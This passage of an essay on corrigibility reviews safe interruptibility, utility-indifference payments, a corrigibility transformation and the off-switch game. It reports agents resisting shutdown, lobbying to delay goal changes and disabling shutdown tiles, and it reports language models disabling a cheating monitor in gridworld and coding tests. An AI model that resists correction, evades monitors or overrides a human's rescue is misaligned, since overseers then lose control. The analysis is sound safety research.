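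These are good reasons not to assume that every AI system will resist correction, but they barely apply to an optimizer that knows nothing of people. Its builders can't give it a goal about people's preferences without giving it some notion of people, and it couldn't interpret an explanation of why someone wants it to stop. The builders can still change how it scores the correction itself.

### Leaving interruptions out of what an agent learns

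Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. In its opening example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. This gives the robot more reason to stay inside, even though the people who interrupted it still wanted the boxes brought in.

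Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a forced change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When the designers' condition for an interruption is met, such as someone pressing a button, the agent follows a substitute policy with probability θ and its usual policy otherwise. The designers start θ below 1 so that the agent can still explore, and raise it towards 1 over time. The aim is for the agent to learn to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

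Whether this works depends on the learning rule, as a small example with two actions shows. Each reward counts half as much as one that arrives a step earlier. Action b earns 0.9 at every step, which adds up to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and nobody interrupts an agent that keeps choosing it. Action a earns 1 at every step, which adds up to 2, but it leads to a place where an interruption forces the agent to do something that earns nothing. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, choosing a is worth at most

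1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 2 = 1.75.

An agent that includes interruptions in its estimates therefore settles on b, and so never goes where anyone can interrupt it.

A standard learning rule called Sarsa leads to this result because it calculates each action's value partly from what the agent does next, including anything an interruption forces it to do. Another standard rule, Q-learning, uses the best next action available, whether or not the agent takes it, so its value for action a stays at 2 however many interruptions occur. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They leave open whether every learning method can be repaired this way.

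The method assumes very little about the signal. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to be interruptible "just in the ways specified by the designers", and mention a red button and a digitally signed message as possible triggers. Any check on the sender happens before the interruption starts, and the learning rule needs no information about who interrupted the agent or why.

### Compensation for a change of goal

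An interruption ends, and the agent then returns to its old goal. An order to go down to 60 and stay there is a lasting change. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent with an input terminal through which authorized people can upload a new goal. The agent also has a fixed outer goal, which is to score well on whatever goal the terminal currently supplies, plus a balancing payment whenever that goal changes. At the step when goal p gives way to goal i, the reward is

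(reward under i) + V(p) − V(i),

where V(p) and V(i) are the scores the agent could expect from then on if it pursued the old goal or the new one.

At the plant, the old goal gives one point per unit. Suppose the new goal gives one point for each unit up to 60 an hour and subtracts one for each unit beyond that. With nine hours left, V(p) is 900 and V(i) is 540, so the payment is 360. An optimizer that leaves the line alone now expects 100 + 900 = 1,000 points whether or not the order comes, while one that cuts the line expects 900.

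Holtman simulated an agent running a factory that builds petrol and electric cars. The agent starts with a goal that favours petrol cars, and people will replace that goal after its sixth action unless it diverts resources to lobbying them. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbied to delay the change, and if its lobbying was effective enough, the change never came. With the term, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying would have been. It built petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars.

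Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to "who or what controls" the terminal's future signals, provided that those signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The agent therefore has no reason to resist the engineer's control, or to protect the signals from a thief or a faulty wire. The proof does not cover the terminal as a physical object, which the agent might take apart for spare parts.

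Holtman's basic model assumes an agent that can predict the whole world, including people. But he states without proof that a learning version would behave the same way if it predicted that the terminal's signal would never change. That version would not need a theory of who uses the terminal.

That prediction is often false, and an agent that plans on it can waste work. In one simulation, the agent stopped production to build extra machinery for petrol cars just before the switch to electric ones, and never used the machinery. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps awarding grants under a policy until the day the policy ends. Orseau and Armstrong, whose agents have a similar weakness, note that an agent scheduled to be shut down every night at 2 a.m. should prepare by putting its work in order, which may require a completely different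 solution.

### Scoring each action as if the agent had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes resistance easy by giving each action two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them. This choice applies only to updates sent through a designated channel. A function τ equals 1 if a signal for such an update arrived during the last action, and 0 otherwise. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if designated updates were certain to leave its goal unchanged.

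The agent's new reward for an action in situation s is

R_C = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [accepts].

Q(s, a₀) is the total score the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused any update. The bracket is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and δ is a small bonus. With δ = 1, the plant optimizer's options score as follows.

| Option | Original score | Transformed score |
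|---|---|---|
| Start work, refuse orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cut the line, refuse orders | 900 | 900 |
| Cut the line, accept orders | 900 | 901 |
| Start work, accept orders | 820 | 1,001 |

Refusing an order loses no points, so cutting the line to avoid one is wasteful, and its score drops below that of refusing. Accepting an order loses no points either, because the new reward scores every action as if the agent had refused. The bonus then makes accepting score higher than refusing, so the optimizer starts work and accepts.

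The agent also considers only the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to protect its goal to get more reward later. Long-term effects count only through the prediction Q. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters its goal could not raise the reward for that action.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee every aspect of corrigibility in all environments of a certain type if the agent maximizes the reward's total over time. The theorem doesn't apply to Hudson's agent, which maximizes only its immediate reward. Thorstad's complaint that solutions to the shutdown problem make systems much less useful also has less force here, because Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed agent performs as well as the original until an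 update arrives.

The incentive does not cover every case. If cutting the line did not lower the score, cutting it and accepting orders would also score 1,001, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel lowers the score at least slightly. An agent may also block corrections as a side effect. If the quickest way to deliver a load were to drive a forklift over the order line, the transformed optimizer would still take that route.

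### Two tiles that switch an agent off

Hudson tested the transformation in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles on which a neural network moves an agent step by step. The agent earned 32 points for reaching a goal, but on the way it had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. Most of the agents could refuse the signal from one tile, the designated channel, but none could refuse the signal from the other, which was undesignated. Each tile had a button that disabled it.

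Hudson trained five kinds of agent, each 64 times from different random starts. The table shows the results first with both tiles active, then with only the designated tile active.

| Agent | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 89%, 92% | 0%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Ordinary | 6%, 8% | 78%, 86% | 11%, 0% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6%, 8% | 78%, 84% | 11%, 0% |
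| Large reward for accepting | 9%, 9% | 75%, 83% | 11%, 0% |
| Unable to refuse | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 62.5%, 79.7% |

Since the tile fired only 90% of the time, the transformed agent accepted shutdown about as often as it could. By contrast, when the designer forced agents to obey every designated order they received, most of them made sure that no such orders arrived.

The other low figures are harder to interpret. An agent that earned 128 points for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal should have accepted almost every time. It accepted in 9% of runs, so training evidently hadn't found its best strategy. All the agents had first practised on routes where they refused shutdown, which may explain the refusals. In another of Hudson's experiments, where accepting an update changed which fruit the agent picked, a large reward worked much better. Those agents accepted 74% to 96%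 of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with 95% to 98% for transformed agents.

The world was also tiny, with one obvious way to block each tile, and practice runs had already shown the agents where the buttons were. The experiment therefore can't show what a system would do if it could discover how to block a channel in ways its designers had never considered.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models faced coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them cheating. They disabled the monitor in 1% of runs, down from 73% without the new instructions. However, those instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show only that they followed an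 instruction.

### The engineer who pulls a cable

Hudson counted disabling the undesignated tile as correct behaviour. When that tile was the only active one, the transformed agent reached the goal in all 64 runs, which is practically impossible for an agent that leaves the tile on. Both tiles had the same effect on the agent, so the only reason to accept one shutdown and prevent the other was that Hudson had designated one of them.

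Suppose the plant's order screen freezes while pressure is rising dangerously. The engineer pulls the power cable of a pump that supplies 40 of the 100 units, and output falls to 60. She is entitled to make this change, and 60 is the level she would have ordered. But τ is 0 because nothing arrived through the designated channel. An optimizer that scores points for output will start a spare pump, much as the simple feedback controller cancelled the worker's push on the valve. If it can learn from the event, it may also lock the cabinet that the cable runs through.

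The transformation removes the incentive to resist designated updates and leaves the original goal's response to everything else unchanged, so it doesn't create this behaviour.

Holtman's simulations include a similar rescue. In a second version of the car factory, people who upload the new goal and still see petrol cars coming out conclude that the terminal is broken, so they attack the factory and disable the machinery for petrol cars. At some levels of lobbying power, the agent with the balancing payment now lobbied to delay the update. The payment grows with what the agent could earn by continuing with its old goal after the update (the V(p) part of the formula), and in that imagined future the attack cuts those earnings short. Delaying the update let the agent build petrol cars for longer before the attack entered the calculation. The incentive to delay disappeared when the lobbying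 was powerful enough to hold off the imagined attack as well, because the payment was then large again.

### Yielding, resisting, or yielding only to stops

Designers have to decide how a machine should respond to interference from outside the designated channels. A machine that knows nothing of people can't tell whether such interference is an accident, an intrusion or a rescue. It could yield to all of it, resist all of it, or yield only when the interference stops the plant.

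Suppose over ten years the plant has 100 accidents, 10 intrusions and 2 rescues of this kind. In each group, half of the events stop the plant and half change its output in some other way. As before, an unnecessary stop counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong output level as a loss of 500. Each failed rescue counts as a loss of 1,000.

| Policy | Accidents | Intrusions | Rescues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
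| Yield to everything | 25,050 | 2,505 | 0 | 27,555 |
| Resist everything | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Yield to stops only | 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,055 |

A machine that yields to everything hardly controls the plant, because every slipped valve sets a new target. If it resists everything instead, it keeps out accidents and intruders but also works against the engineer when she most needs it to give way. It may even injure her by restarting a pump while her hands are inside.

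Yielding only to stops lets an intruder halt the plant but not steer it. It also allows a rescue that only requires switching something off, but not one that needs, say, more cooling. Given these losses, yielding only to stops is better than resisting everything if more than about one in 1,000 outside stops is a rescue, which is consistent with the earlier threshold for stop signals. An intruder could undo this advantage by causing hundreds of false stops. The policy is also wrong for machines that are dangerous to stop, such as ventilators.

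It isn't always clear what counts as a stop. When the engineer pulls the cable, she stops a pump but only slows the plant. If the rule forbids the optimizer to restart or replace any part that an outside cause has switched off, her rescue works, but an intruder could steer the plant by choosing which pumps to switch off. If the rule covers only the plant as a whole, the intruder can't do that, but the optimizer may start the spare pump and undo her rescue.

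A rule about what to do after a stop also doesn't keep an optimizer from preventing one. An optimizer that must stay off once someone has pulled its cable has a reason to lock the cabinet beforehand, just as Hudson's agents that could not refuse shutdown went to the button first. Designating the cable as another channel wouldn't help, because Hudson's method relies on the agent being able to refuse an update without penalty, and a pump can't refuse a loss of power. Designers could instead try to calculate each action's score as if pulled cables had no effect, but they would have to do the same for tripped breakers, closed water valves and everything else a desperate person might try, and they can't list methods they don't foresee.

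### A robot that learns from being switched off

A machine that models people could respond to the cable differently. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

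Suppose keeping the plant at 100 is worth 10 to the engineer with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the engineer knows which case holds and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits because her choice gives it information it lacks. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, so waiting is still best if she errs less than 40% of the time.

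If lightning switches the robot off half the time, whatever the plan is worth, waiting is worth half of 2, or 1, so the robot does better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise think that a self-driving car should not let a toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

The robot thus distinguishes sources of interference by how much they reveal about the value of its plan. The same reasoning could extend to a pulled cable. The robot would have a reason to stay off if it recognized the engineer's hand, but not if it saw a falling box. But Hudson points out that the argument works only for a system that already aims at what is good for a person, and nobody knows how to build that aim in reliably.

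A machine that knows nothing about people can't reason about the engineer's choice, but its designers could give it a summary, such as a 90% probability that its current plan is bad if the switch is pressed. The summary doesn't refer to people, but it is correct only while competent people control the switch. A machine that kept it up to date would in effect be learning about people, because it would be estimating how reliable its overseers are.

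In Nayebi's design, deference depends less on people's judgement. The design rewards the agent directly for waiting and puts that reward ahead of the task, so the agent waits even for a person who often chooses badly. This is closer to what a machine that knows nothing of people could do, but it again covers only the switch its designers had in mind.

### What is left for human-ignorant designs

In the case of the two identical signals, one comes from the engineer and the other from an intruder, so legitimacy is not an intrinsic property of signals. If it were, a machine that knows nothing of people would be fairly easy to correct, because its builders could add a detector that let it accept the engineer's corrections and resist the intruder's.

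If a machine can recognize legitimacy only by understanding people and their rules, its builders can give it some of that understanding, which brings back the risk of manipulation. Otherwise, they have to accept that it will treat some rescues as accidents.

With a protected channel, neither the machine nor its designer has to judge whether each correction is legitimate. Orseau and Armstrong, Holtman, and Hudson all rely on this, and their methods suit an optimizer that knows nothing of people because it never has to work out who is correcting it. But the machine's safety then depends heavily on the channel working. If the engineer has two channels that each fail independently in one emergency out of 100, both will fail in only one out of 10,000, and she will seldom need to pull a cable. Builders can also keep cables and breakers out of the machine's reach. In the opening example, the optimizer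 stood to lose at most 360 points from an order, so it would never have gained by blocking one if blocking had lost it more than that. Builders can also limit what the machine controls, so that a failed rescue does less harm.

The machine may still learn things from corrections, such as which outputs tend to prompt them, but this arrangement gives it less to gain by using that knowledge to avoid them.

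Designers who choose the channel only move the question of legitimacy from the machine to themselves. Hudson raises a version of this worry, that a system that accepts updates will also accept one that turns it from a socially useful goal to somebody's private interest. A corrigible system running a plant, for example, would accept an update from a manager who wants to create a shortage of a medicine. Hudson therefore wants care over which channels designers designate, who may use them and for what, perhaps with regulation or oversight bodies.

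Moving the question of legitimacy from the machine to the choice of channel still has an advantage, because designers can write down that choice before anyone sends an order, and employees, courts and neighbours can read and dispute it. A machine that judged legitimacy for itself would do so afresh for each order, by a process its overseers might be unable to inspect.

The advantage depends on other people being able to change the choice. Suppose a court rules that the company has misused the plant and sends a technician to replace the key. If the company won't cooperate, the technician has to open the cabinet and replace the key by hand. The optimizer then counts this as interference by an undesignated route, even if the court order is valid. To avoid this, the designers would have to give the court its own channel before any dispute began.
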